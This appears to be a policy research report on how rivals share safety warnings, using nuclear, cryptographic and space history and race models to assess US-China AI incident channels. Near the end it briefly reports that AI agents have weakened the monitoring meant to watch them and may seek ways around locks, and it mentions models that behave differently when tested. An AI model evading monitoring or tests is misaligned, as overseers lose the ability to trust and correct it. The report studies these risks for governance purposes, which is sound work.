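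The two texts nearly match, except that the White House text calls the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term. Each describes the incident channel in one sentence and does not define an incident, name an operator or set a deadline for a warning or a reply. The 1971 accident agreement listed the events each side had to report and specified the hotline for urgent messages.

Bessent has since given two descriptions of what would trigger a warning. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of serious incidents involving a country's own models. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, whoever learned of the attack might have to give a warning under the first description, while under the second that duty might fall to China, which would probably know nothing about the attack.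 Neither description clearly covers a case like the Medicare breach, in which an American model entered the systems of a third country.

Governments also depend on companies to tell them about incidents. Lim and Kok's article describes private-sector involvement as a missing element, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom they interviewed, doubts that the channel will be used effectively. California and New York may receive reports from American developers, but the Treasury can't warn Beijing about an incident that nobody has reported to it. A warning may also go unanswered. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

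Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel could still work without deep trust, because the two sides need only recognize that they share vulnerabilities. He wants them to name contacts, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with "selective sharing," in which each side shares limited information about incidents, including ones already public, before they negotiate detailed duties. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment would add technical talks on how to confine a dangerous model and how to test one that behaves differently when it detects a test. These subjects are useful to both sides but carry some risk of spillover.

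Political resistance limits how far such talks can go. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on November 10 that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release." They would then share protective techniques as well as emergency warnings, but he was describing a plan, and China's public summary of the agreement didn't mention it.

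Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen later that month. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

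## What the cases have in common and where they differ

AI companies and governments began exchanging safety warnings only about three years ago, and nobody can yet say what most of those exchanges achieved. The table therefore compares fourteen nuclear, cryptographic and space episodes, whose outcomes are known. "Shared harm" measures how much the holder of the information stood to lose from an accident or security failure on the other side. "Spillover" includes what a third country could have learned through a leak. An episode counts as partly shared if the recipient learned something useful but the holder kept back a detail that mattered. The ratings are rough, and anyone who makes them already knows how each episode ended.

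| Episode | Parties | Information | Shared harm | Spillover | Accident or crisis first | Channel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish work on Enigma, 1939 | Prospective allies | Weakness in an enemy's code | High | Low | German takeover of Czechoslovakia | Secret meeting | Shared |
| Churchill's warning about American codes, 1942 | Allies | Weakness | High | Medium | American entry into the war | Private letter | Partly shared |
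| British warning about Soviet ciphers, 1943 | Wary allies | Weakness | High | High | German invasion | Liaison officers | Partly shared |
| American reactor data for Britain, 1946–1954 | Allies | Capability know-how | Low | High | Spy scandal | None | Withheld |
| Kyshtym explosion, 1957 | Rivals | Accident report | Low | Low | The explosion itself | None | Withheld |
| Bondarenko's death, 1961 | Rivals | Accident report | Low | Low | The fire itself | None | Withheld |
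| Idea of the PAL, 1962 | Rivals | Protective technique | High | Low | Cuban missile crisis | Public speech | Partly shared |
| Warhead help for France, 1970s | Allies at odds | Protective technique and know-how | Medium | High | None | Secret talks | Partly shared |
| Cause of the Soyuz 11 deaths, 1973 | Rivals with a joint project | Accident report | Medium | Low | The deaths themselves | Engineers' meeting | Shared |
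| Design rules for DES, 1970s | Intelligence agency and the public | Protective technique | Medium | High | None | Published standard | Partly shared |
| Chernobyl's control rods, 1986 | Rivals | Accident report | Low | Low | The accident itself | Conference | Partly shared |
| WANO, from 1989 | Operators from rival blocs | Accident reports | High | Low | Chernobyl | Confidential exchange | Shared |
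| PALs for China, 1990s | Rivals | Protective technique | High | High | None | Laboratory exchange | Withheld |
| Warhead safety with Russia, 1994–2007 | Former rivals | Protective technique | High | Medium | Soviet collapse | Joint laboratory work | Shared |

### Friendly relations and shared harm

Friendly relations are a surprisingly poor predictor of how much the parties shared. Of the five episodes between allies or near-allies, only the Polish disclosure of Enigma ended in full sharing. Churchill's letter, the British warning to Moscow and the American help for France involved only partial sharing, and the United States cut Britain off from reactor data a year after they had won the war as allies. Rivals and former rivals did slightly better, with full sharing in three of eight episodes.

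Cooperation in these cases coincided more with improving relations than with friendly ones. The Soyuz 11 briefing, the founding of WANO and the Russian warhead exchange all came when Moscow and the West were getting along better than they had for years. Cooperation could also end when relations worsened. As Hecker recounts, Khrushchev promised to help China build a bomb, but the help stopped in the late 1950s when the two governments fell out. The PAL speech is the exception. McNaughton gave it two months after the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly gone to war.

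Fear of shared harm better explains when holders shared what they knew. In seven episodes, the holder stood to lose a lot from the other side's failure, and in six of those it shared at least part of its knowledge. In the four where it stood to lose little, it shared nothing in three. The nuclear operators are the clearest case, and WANO's *Our history* gives the lesson of Chernobyl as "an event at one plant impacted every plant." China is the main exception, since an unauthorized Chinese launch could have been catastrophic for the United States, yet Washington withheld its weapon-lock technology.

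A country has more reason to share safety information when another country's accident could harm it. Chernobyl's fallout gave Sweden a strong reason to ask what had happened, but the Soviet Union had little reason to answer, because no foreign operator had an RBMK and so it wouldn't have suffered from another country's ignorance of the control-rod fault. It gave its partial account because other governments already knew about the accident and were demanding an explanation.

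### Separability, shocks and contacts

None of the five episodes with high spillover ended in full sharing. Information that a party can separate from the contested capability is easier to give away, but Soviet officials also hid Kyshtym and Bondarenko's death, from which a rival would have learned nothing about bombs or rockets. The Chinese request for locks also fits this explanation poorly. According to Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos official who visited China's weapons sites, Chinese scientists asked in the early 1990s for help with older PALs, which were simple enough to explain in outline. They didn't get that help either. So separability seems necessary for full sharing, but holders still need some other reason to share. Engineers can also make information more separable, as the designers of the TOBOS monitor did.

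A shock came before all four episodes of full sharing, but also before three of the four refusals. One side could hide Kyshtym and the chamber fire, so they put no pressure on anyone to share, whereas the whole world knew that the Soyuz 11 crew had died. Even a public shock can discourage sharing. The exposure of Alan Nunn May as a Soviet spy helped persuade Congress to end atomic sharing with Britain, because it reminded people of leaks rather than accidents.

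Shocks also lead to cooperation faster when a channel for sharing information already exists. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) was founded three years after Chernobyl. After Fukushima, WANO sent its members a special report within six days, and every other nuclear plant in the world sent a detailed response within two months, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*.

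The engineers involved in the Soyuz 11 briefing and the Russian warhead exchange already knew one another, which helps explain why both took place. RAND draws a similar lesson from the PAL, that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. But earlier contact can't explain the first PAL disclosure, since American and Soviet weapons designers had almost none in 1962. The British warning to Moscow was evasive even after two years of liaison.

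The wartime codebreakers show how contacts can grow. Before mid-1940, British and American attempts to trade secret equipment had failed. *The First Americans* (Sherman, 2016) describes how the British ambassador then offered Roosevelt technical secrets without demanding anything in return. Tizard's mission followed, and his openness about radar may have prompted the American army to propose an exchange on codes. At Bletchley Park in early 1941, the Americans' gift of their replica cipher machine persuaded London to discuss Enigma after all.

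Personal contact could also settle whether Britain had really stopped reading American diplomatic messages, which Churchill's letter had left open. In a wartime report released by the NSA, an American visitor wrote that he had decided to believe the British denial because of what he had seen in England and his opinion of Alastair Denniston, who ran the British office for diplomatic codes.

However, politicians can override contacts between scientists, as Congress did with Britain in 1946, or prevent them from forming. According to Hecker, the US National Academy of Sciences tried to revive contacts with China in 1963 but made little progress until Nixon's visit in 1972. About five delegations a year then traveled in each direction. Agnew's invitation to China came through Yang Fujia, a physicist who had been friends with a Los Alamos scientist since both worked in Copenhagen in 1964, but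 the friendship was useful only after their governments changed policy.

### Ways to share without full disclosure

Partial sharing was the most common outcome in the table, and the cases use the same few methods. The simplest is to release only the concept, as McNaughton did with the PAL. This gives the recipient no reason to suspect a kill switch, but it works only for a device that a competent engineer could design after hearing what it does, which rules out a modern PAL.

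The holder of a secret can also release a fix without explaining the reason for it, as IBM and the NSA did with DES. Outsiders may still work out part of the reason, and Coppersmith notes that other researchers inferred several of the secret design rules by studying the published cipher. Withholding the reason is safest when users can't undo the fix, as with DES. Chernobyl's operators, by contrast, were given a minimum margin of control rods without being told the reason for it, and they went below it.

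Another method is to confirm or correct the other side's own design, as in the negative guidance to France. American scientists reportedly steered Russian colleagues similarly during the warhead exchange. Such conversations can stray from the intended topic, so agreeing on the questions beforehand is safer. In 2000 Los Alamos showed Russian visitors an instrument that measured the radiation from a plutonium container but displayed only yes or no. One question was whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material. An inspector could learn that the container passed the test without seeing the measurement, which could have revealed something about the weapon's design.

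Two sides that need their equipment to work together can build a neutral joint device and keep their own machinery private. The Combined Cipher Machine and the Apollo-Soyuz docking system worked this way. Such devices take a long time to develop and deploy. The cipher machine took 22 months to reach all the British and American services, and the docking system took over three years from agreement to flight. The hotline was quicker because the two governments could buy a machine that already existed.

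Finally, members of a group can report to one another in confidence, as WANO's members do, though the topics covered can leave gaps. The World Nuclear Association says WANO's reviews focus on how operators run their plants, not on design or siting. This focus made the reviews easier for competing companies to accept, but a review of operations alone could have missed the fault in Chernobyl's control rods.

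### Whether racing caused the secrecy

If racing caused the secrecy, we would expect officials to have hidden information mainly from competitors, and mainly when it would have helped those competitors catch up. Some of the secrecy fits this pattern. The NSA wanted to keep its lead over foreign codebreakers, and American officials worried that explaining modern nuclear weapon locks (PALs) to China would reveal information about American warheads.

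Competition doesn't explain much of this secrecy, because officials also hid safety information from their own side, and warning its own reactor crews wouldn't make a country fall behind in a race. Soviet engineers told NASA more about the Soyuz 11 accident than Soviet citizens heard, and one Soviet ministry kept the lesson of the Leningrad reactor accident from another. According to the blog post *The Soviet Union’s pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, Soviet power reactors had at least thirteen serious accidents before Chernobyl, and the authorities kept information about them even from the industry's own managers.

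Prestige explains the silence about Bondarenko and much of the misleading account given in Vienna. Domestic politics explains why Macmillan published only a summary of the Windscale report, and why a CIA official advised in 1978 against releasing anything on Kyshtym. In the Chinese case, politics and fear of spillover are hard to separate, since the Cox report turned a worry about secrets into a public scandal.

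Law held back cooperation most in the case of Britain after 1946, and much less in the case of France. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Bush administration called the exchanges with France "confidential" but not covert, since both governments knew about them.

The Soviet Union most likely kept the Kyshtym accident secret out of habit. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Soviet news agency Tass said in 1989 that the accident had stayed secret because it happened at a military plant. The military connection explains why the file was classified, but not why foreign engineers shouldn't be told that a cooling system had failed.

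The arms race still contributed to this, because it was why the plant was built and kept secret. After Mayak helped produce the first Soviet bomb, Moscow demanded more bombs in less time, and more than 17,000 workers received excessive radiation doses between 1948 and 1958, as Rabl recounts on the Environment and Society Portal. The race encouraged carelessness that made an accident likely, and it led to secrecy rules that kept accidents hidden. Officials could then follow those rules for decades without asking whether a particular secret still gave them an advantage.

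### Secrecy after a race ends

Secrecy often outlasted the contest that had justified it. Sherman notes that the general public did not learn of Bletchley Park's work until three decades after the war. The Soviet Union took 32 years to admit the Kyshtym explosion. Coppersmith published the DES design rules in 1994, four years after differential cryptanalysis, the attack they were meant to resist, became public.

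Some of these secrets may still have been useful, since codebreaking methods from one war can work against other countries' machines afterward. But secrets can also persist by default, because an official has to take responsibility for disclosing them. The 1978 memo in the CIA archive listed the action required as "None" and noted that nobody was pressing the agency to release what it had on Kyshtym.

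The end of a race made some sharing easier. The Soviet Union explained the Soyuz 11 deaths four years after it lost the race to the Moon, and the Russian warhead exchange began after the Cold War. In both cases the two sides also had a new joint task. When a common task ends, secrecy can increase. Britain and the United States shared more atomic information while they feared a German bomb than in the decade after Germany's defeat.

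### Limits of the sample

Fourteen episodes are too few to separate five explanations. Shared harm was among the explanations that fit best, with refusals in three of the four low-harm episodes but only one of the seven high-harm ones. If refusals had fallen among those eleven episodes at random, a split at least this lopsided in the expected direction would occur about 9% of the time. The same calculation gives about 13% for the finding that no high-spillover episode ended in full sharing.

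Changing a single rating can weaken these results a lot. The Windscale fire hurt the American nuclear industry, as Seaborg complained, so one could argue that the United States had a high stake in British reactor safety. Rating that stake as high raises the 9% to 28%.

The explanations also overlap. The Russian exchange combined better relations, high shared harm, a preceding shock and experienced staff, so we can't tell from it which of these mattered. The PAL speech is more informative because McNaughton gave it without friendly relations or close technical contacts. That makes shared harm and low spillover more plausible as causes, though this inference rests on a single speech.

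The episodes are also not independent. WANO copied much of INPO, and the American exchange with China began partly because the one with Russia had gone well. People who had seen one arrangement succeed were more willing to try another, so counting both as separate evidence overstates how much they show.

Most of these episodes are also famous, usually because something went badly wrong or a secret came out. Historians are less likely to learn of a private warning that prevented an accident, or of a secret that was successfully kept. Nixon's decision to help France stayed hidden until 1989, according to the Wilson Center. Churchill hoped Roosevelt would burn his letter about American codes, but a carbon copy survives in the Churchill Archives Centre. American and British archives are also more open than Soviet or Chinese ones, so historians often have to guess at the motives of officials in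 Moscow and Beijing.

Above all, nobody can rerun these episodes with a different decision. The table records whether information reached the other side, not whether it made anyone safer. Soviet engineers may already have had the idea of a coded lock, and NASA might have ignored a report of Bondarenko's death as it ignored its own fires. Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island come closest to a fair test, but a warning would have helped only if the Three Mile Island crew had read it and remembered it on the morning of the accident.

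## What mathematical models of races say about disclosure

With a mathematical model, researchers can change one thing, such as what a competitor knows, and keep everything else the same, which historians can't do. Most models of technology races start from the trade-off described in the first section, in which each competitor divides its effort between speed and safety. How much safety a competitor gives up depends on how close it thinks the race is, so information about progress can change the risk.

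### Who knows what in the simplest race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the technology first. That team succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

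Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, so each expects to win half the time. If one team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, disaster becomes more likely by the same tiny amount. The gain and the loss balance when s × e / μ = 1/2, so both teams choose s = μ/(2e), or full safety (s = 1) if μ/(2e) is more than 1.

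The other two cases work similarly. The table applies the formulas to two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Disaster risk, capabilities 1.5 and 1.2 | Disaster risk, capabilities 1.8 and 0.3 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | μ/(2e) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | Own capability/(1 + e) | 25% | 10% | 33% |
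| Both capabilities | Gap between the teams/e | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Knowing a rival's position raises the risk when the teams are close. The team at 1.2 can drop all its precautions and score 1.2, so the team at 1.5 can keep a safety level of at most 0.3 without falling behind. When the gap is wide, knowing the rival's position lowers the risk because the leader can see that it will win even with full precautions.

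Which effect is larger on average depends on the other settings. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the average risk is 50% under complete ignorance, 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge. Complete ignorance is safest in both examples, but competitors can't easily return to it. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would work, but frontier developers now publish test scores.

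Increasing the number of teams from two to five, with e and μ as in the table, also raises the risk under complete ignorance from 0% to 60%. In a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more firms similarly shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

### When luck helps decide the winner

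In that model the team with the higher score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10.

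Whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how little luck affects the outcome. Under private knowledge, each state knows only its own capability; under public knowledge, it knows its rivals' too. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. In a decisive race, closely matched states that know each other's capabilities have the most to gain from cutting corners. When luck matters more, they gain little by it and quickly restore their precautions, while states that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. It is never more dangerous for states to know no capabilities at all than for each to know only its own.

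In the basic version of the model, only the winner's precautions matter. This doesn't fit the nuclear record, because the Windscale fire happened in Britain, which was well behind the leaders. Emery-Xu and colleagues also analyze races in which the loser's carelessness also affects the risk, and find them more dangerous. Each state benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care.

### The missile gap and Sputnik

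Emery-Xu and colleagues give the race to build intercontinental missiles as a historical example of a large gap under private information. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The Americans hurried to build their own. In 1961 they learned that the Soviets had only 4 missiles, compared with their own 40.

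This supports the idea that a country that thinks it is behind will race harder, as the Allies did when they overestimated the German bomb project. But the Americans had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the buildup came after they learned they were ahead. The episode also fits the model imperfectly, because states in the private-information case are uncertain about their rivals but right on average, whereas the Americans in 1957 were wrong.

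Sputnik is an example of close rivals who could see each other's progress. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite program only after the Soviet launch. An American attempt failed in December, and a satellite reached orbit four months after Sputnik. This is good evidence that visible progress makes a rival hurry, but weaker evidence that it makes the rival careless.

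The example given of secrecy between close competitors is South Africa, but its case is weak evidence of how two evenly matched rivals behave. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, but it wasn't competing with the superpowers for a lead. It mainly needed to avoid isolation and retaliation.

An experiment gives more direct evidence on what people do when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

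Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. These patterns need confirmation, because the researchers found them in exploratory analyses after their planned tests had failed. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one side's accident harms both.

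### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In the models above, competitors choose their safety levels once. If they can instead watch each other and respond, information also lets each slow down on condition that the other does too.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

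In the simplest version, the disaster risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. If that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, a joint slowdown is stable and endless racing is not. Between these limits, a joint slowdown and endless racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

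The slowdown is harder to sustain when firms can hide their work. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed and new models stay secret for six months. A firm that cheats during that time gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator. But in the one-shot models, the same disclosure could lead two close rivals to take less care over safety.

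Transparency can also backfire when trust is limited. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in transparency can therefore make an early stop unstable. A large enough improvement makes it stable again.

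The 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests supports the main argument about monitoring, since it took effect only after the two sides had worked out how to measure each other's explosions. Better relations between them also helped.

### Sharing discoveries for credit

Academic scientists routinely share results with competitors. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* describes two models that explain why. In Heesen's model, a scientist who publishes a partial result gets credit for it at once but gives up a head start on the next step. Publishing is the better choice if the credit for each step matches its difficulty, or if early steps earn more credit relative to their difficulty. In Strevens's model, scientists agree to share because sharing makes each of them more likely to succeed without changing who is likely to finish first.

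The events of 1939 and 1940 fit the first model well. Credit for discoveries influenced both Joliot's decision to publish and the design of Breit's plan to withhold papers. The model fails when the last step is worth far more than the earlier ones, as it was for the bomb and might be for transformative AI. Strevens's result doesn't hold if one side gains more from an exchange than the other, which is the same spillover problem.

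### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leader might share discoveries to persuade a laggard to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain between two states. Research can produce discoveries but can also cause failures that harm both states, and at some unknown point a discovery leads to transformative AI. Under the bargain, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard does no research of its own and so gives up transformative AI. If either state breaks the deal, the race resumes.

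In one example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of making a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of leading to transformative AI. The bargain holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead.

- With a gap of one, the laggard refuses, because it has a good chance of overtaking.
- With a gap of two, both prefer the bargain to a race.
- With a gap of three or more, the leader refuses, because it will probably win without giving anything away.

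The exact gap depends on the values used in the model. If losing the race does much less harm, the leader won't share whatever the gap, because it has less to fear from the laggard. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a large enough gap prevents a race by itself, and the laggard may drop out without getting anything in return.

Sharing discoveries with a laggard can keep it from racing when paying it money would fail. As the leader pulls ahead, it has less reason to keep paying, and a laggard that expects this will resume the race early. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough that its threat to resume the race stays credible. The agreement can also survive some secrecy, since a laggard may not bother with hidden research if, for example, transformative AI is far off or failures have severe consequences.

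Stafford and Trager compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons. Other countries, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, demanded help with civilian nuclear technology in return, and the final text of 1968 promised it. Critics point out that the United States also helped countries outside the treaty, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to seek weapons. The treaty is an example of the bargain, but it is uncertain how much the help contributed to restraint.

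British and American cooperation on the bomb matches part of the theory. The Americans stopped sharing when they were far ahead and resumed once Britain had a hydrogen bomb, as the model would predict for a leader. But Britain never gave up its weapons work, and fear of losing a race to Britain wasn't why the Americans shared.

### A warning that hints at progress

In the models so far, competitors either know about capabilities or do not. Ding uses the model introduced in the first section to ask when a laboratory will reveal a danger if the warning also hints at its progress. The rival believes the warning because the laboratory can warn only if it has evidence that others can verify. The model uses these quantities.

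- q is the chance that a laboratory with evidence of a hazard is advanced.
- u is the belief at which the rival speeds up. If the rival thinks the sender is more likely than this to be advanced, speeding up pays.
- b is the sender's benefit from warning, including a lower risk of accidents and any outside reward.
- K_H and K_L are the losses that an advanced laboratory and a less advanced one suffer if the rival speeds up. K_H is larger, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose.
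- C is the upper limit of the reporting cost. Each laboratory's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and C.

If the rival speeds up after a fraction x of warnings, a laboratory warns only when its reporting cost is below b − K × x, where K is the laboratory's own value. The share of laboratories that report a hazard they have found is therefore (b − K × x)/C.

Take q = 0.6, u = 0.5, K_H = 2, K_L = 1 and C = 5. Ding first calculates a threshold:

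b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1/0.1 = 4

Below the threshold, the rival speeds up after a fraction b/b† of warnings. (The model also requires C to exceed b + K_H, so b has to stay below 3 here and the threshold is never reached.)

| | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 25% | 50% |
| Advanced laboratories that report a hazard | 10% | 20% |
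| Other laboratories that report a hazard | 15% | 30% |
| Rival's belief that a sender is advanced | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hazard findings that lead to a warning and a faster rival | 3% | 12% |

To see why the rival's belief stays at 0.5, suppose b = 2 and the rival never reacted. Both kinds of laboratory would report 40% of the time, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced ones, so the rival would want to speed up after every warning. But if it did, advanced laboratories would gain nothing by warning and would keep quiet. All warnings would then come from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to hurry. The two sides settle where the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not, which happens when exactly half the warnings come from advanced laboratories.

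Raising b from 1 to 2 leads some laboratories that had kept quiet to publish warnings, and the increase is proportionally larger among advanced laboratories. If the rival still sped up after only 25% of warnings, the share of warnings that came from advanced laboratories would rise to 56%. The rival therefore speeds up more often, until enough advanced laboratories stop publishing warnings to bring that share back to 50%. An official who checked only the number and content of published warnings would see more of them, from the same mix of laboratories, and could miss that rivals were speeding up more often.

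The belief stays exactly constant as b changes because the model assumes one rival with one threshold. If rivals differ in how costly it is for them to speed up, the belief rises a little with b, but less than it would if they didn't react. The prediction also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the sender's lead is too large to overcome, news of it discourages the rival instead.

Another possible outcome at b = 1 is that no laboratory ever warns. A rival might then take a first warning as proof of an advanced project and be certain to speed up, so no laboratory would gain by warning first. Ding considers this outcome fragile, because less advanced laboratories have the most to gain from warning first and a rival should realize that.

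### Subsidies and confidential channels

A subsidy for warnings, such as money, good publicity or legal protection, raises b. Suppose, as in Ding's illustration in the first section, that each warning lowers the accident probability by 3 percentage points through better defenses, and that each time a rival speeds up, the probability rises by 4 points. In the example above, the probability then falls by an average of 0.24 points per hazard finding at b = 1, 0.27 at b = 1.5 and 0.24 at b = 2. Beyond b = 1.5, the harm from faster rivals grows more quickly than the benefit of extra warnings.

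Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always lower the risk in this model, because a laboratory that shares in the accident losses and gains nothing else from warning would keep quiet if it expected the warning to make an accident more likely. This result doesn't extend to a company that also gains publicity from warning, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

A confidential channel lets a laboratory warn defenders without the rival finding out. Suppose a public warning is worth b = 2 and a confidential report is worth 1.8, because it reaches fewer defenders. An advanced laboratory will report confidentially whenever the expected loss from a public warning, K_H × x, exceeds the difference of 0.2, which happens once the rival reacts to more than 10% of public warnings. If all the advanced laboratories switched to confidential reports, the rival would stop reacting, so the reaction rate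 settles at 10%.

As long as some laboratories still warn publicly, the total share of advanced laboratories reporting a hazard rises from 20% to 36%, and the share of other laboratories rises from 30% to 38%. The rival's belief after a public warning is still 0.5. A subsidy is also less risky when both channels are available. One that rewards public and confidential reports equally doesn't change the difference between them, so it doesn't make the rival react more often.

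This works only if the channel hides the report from rivals. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't, because its members are the rivals. Reporting to a government clearinghouse or directly to the people who maintain the software comes closer. Even these channels can leak, as British and American secrets did through Cairncross and Fuchs.

### Testing the warning model against history

None of the fourteen episodes in the previous section clearly shows a safety warning speeding up a rival. News of progress did so more clearly, as with Sputnik and with the French papers on fission, which prompted German physicists to write to their government. The episodes are therefore better evidence that news of progress can cause racing than that safety warnings convey such news.

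Most of the accident reports in the record would also have given rivals little reason to speed up. Kyshtym and Chernobyl suggested carelessness or bad design rather than a lead that anyone needed to chase, which in the model's terms means that q was below u. The model applies better to findings that a system is dangerous because it is capable, such as the flaws that Mythos found, than to a report that an operator misread a stuck valve.

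Ding also finds that silence never makes the rival speed up. This is reasonable when most projects have nothing to report, but Flerov saw the missing papers on fission as a reason to speed up, because he knew that physicists had been publishing. AI developers that regularly publish test results could likewise give themselves away by suddenly withholding one.

These models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker that weighs its own losses. The Soviet government often didn't behave like one. For example, one ministry kept the findings on the Leningrad accident from another. Changing what the Americans knew, or how hostile they were, would not have gotten those findings to Chernobyl's operators.

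## Arguments for and against applying this history to advanced AI

Anyone who applies the history of nuclear weapons, codes and spaceflight to AI has to show that AI is similar enough. The similarity is clearest in the harm that competitors would share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists three dangers in a race to build AI far more intelligent than people: a rival could win, the race could start a war, or the winner could lose control of the AI. Past arms races carried the first two dangers. Loss of control is new, and it would hurt the winner along with everyone else, so each competitor has a reason to want the others to be careful.

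Serious misuse gives them a similar reason. If a terrorist stole an American model and used it to make a contagious biological weapon, the disease could kill people in China too. In the fourteen episodes compared earlier, parties that stood to lose a lot from the other side's failure usually shared at least part of what they knew.

Countries and companies may also be able to share some protective techniques without sharing the capability itself. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a method that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval. A country could share it if doing so lowered the overall risk and revealed no commercial or military secrets. That method is hypothetical, but competitors can already copy Anthropic's published filters without getting a more capable model.

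Hostility alone doesn't rule out sharing either, since American officials described the permissive action link (PAL) to the Soviet Union two months after the Cuban missile crisis. American and Chinese AI researchers also know each other much better than American and Soviet weapons designers did in 1962. Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States and China collaborate on AI research more than any other pair of countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety.

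### A "PAL for AI"

A "PAL for AI" would be a protective technique that a country could share even with a rival, as the Americans shared the idea of the nuclear lock. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* mentions this proposal and says that Jeffrey Ding's history of nuclear locks can help in judging whether it is feasible.

The most literal version is a lock on an autonomous weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the US National Security Commission on AI, recommends standard features that would stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming such weapons. Engineers could probably describe a simple lock without explaining how the weapon chooses its targets.

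A general-purpose model is harder to lock, because a thief can copy the model without the lock. Developers could encrypt the model's weights so that they run only on hardware that holds the right key. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on standards for such hardware while keeping their own security measures secret. Encryption wouldn't help with open-weight models.

People who worry about losing control want a lock for another purpose, to stop the model from acting without permission. Unlike a bomb, an AI agent might look for a way around its lock. OpenAI's agents have already weakened the monitoring meant to watch them. The Americans also had a working device to describe in 1962. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that even the leading scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so nobody yet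 has an equivalent to share.

If somebody invents one, the 1962 example would apply only under certain conditions.

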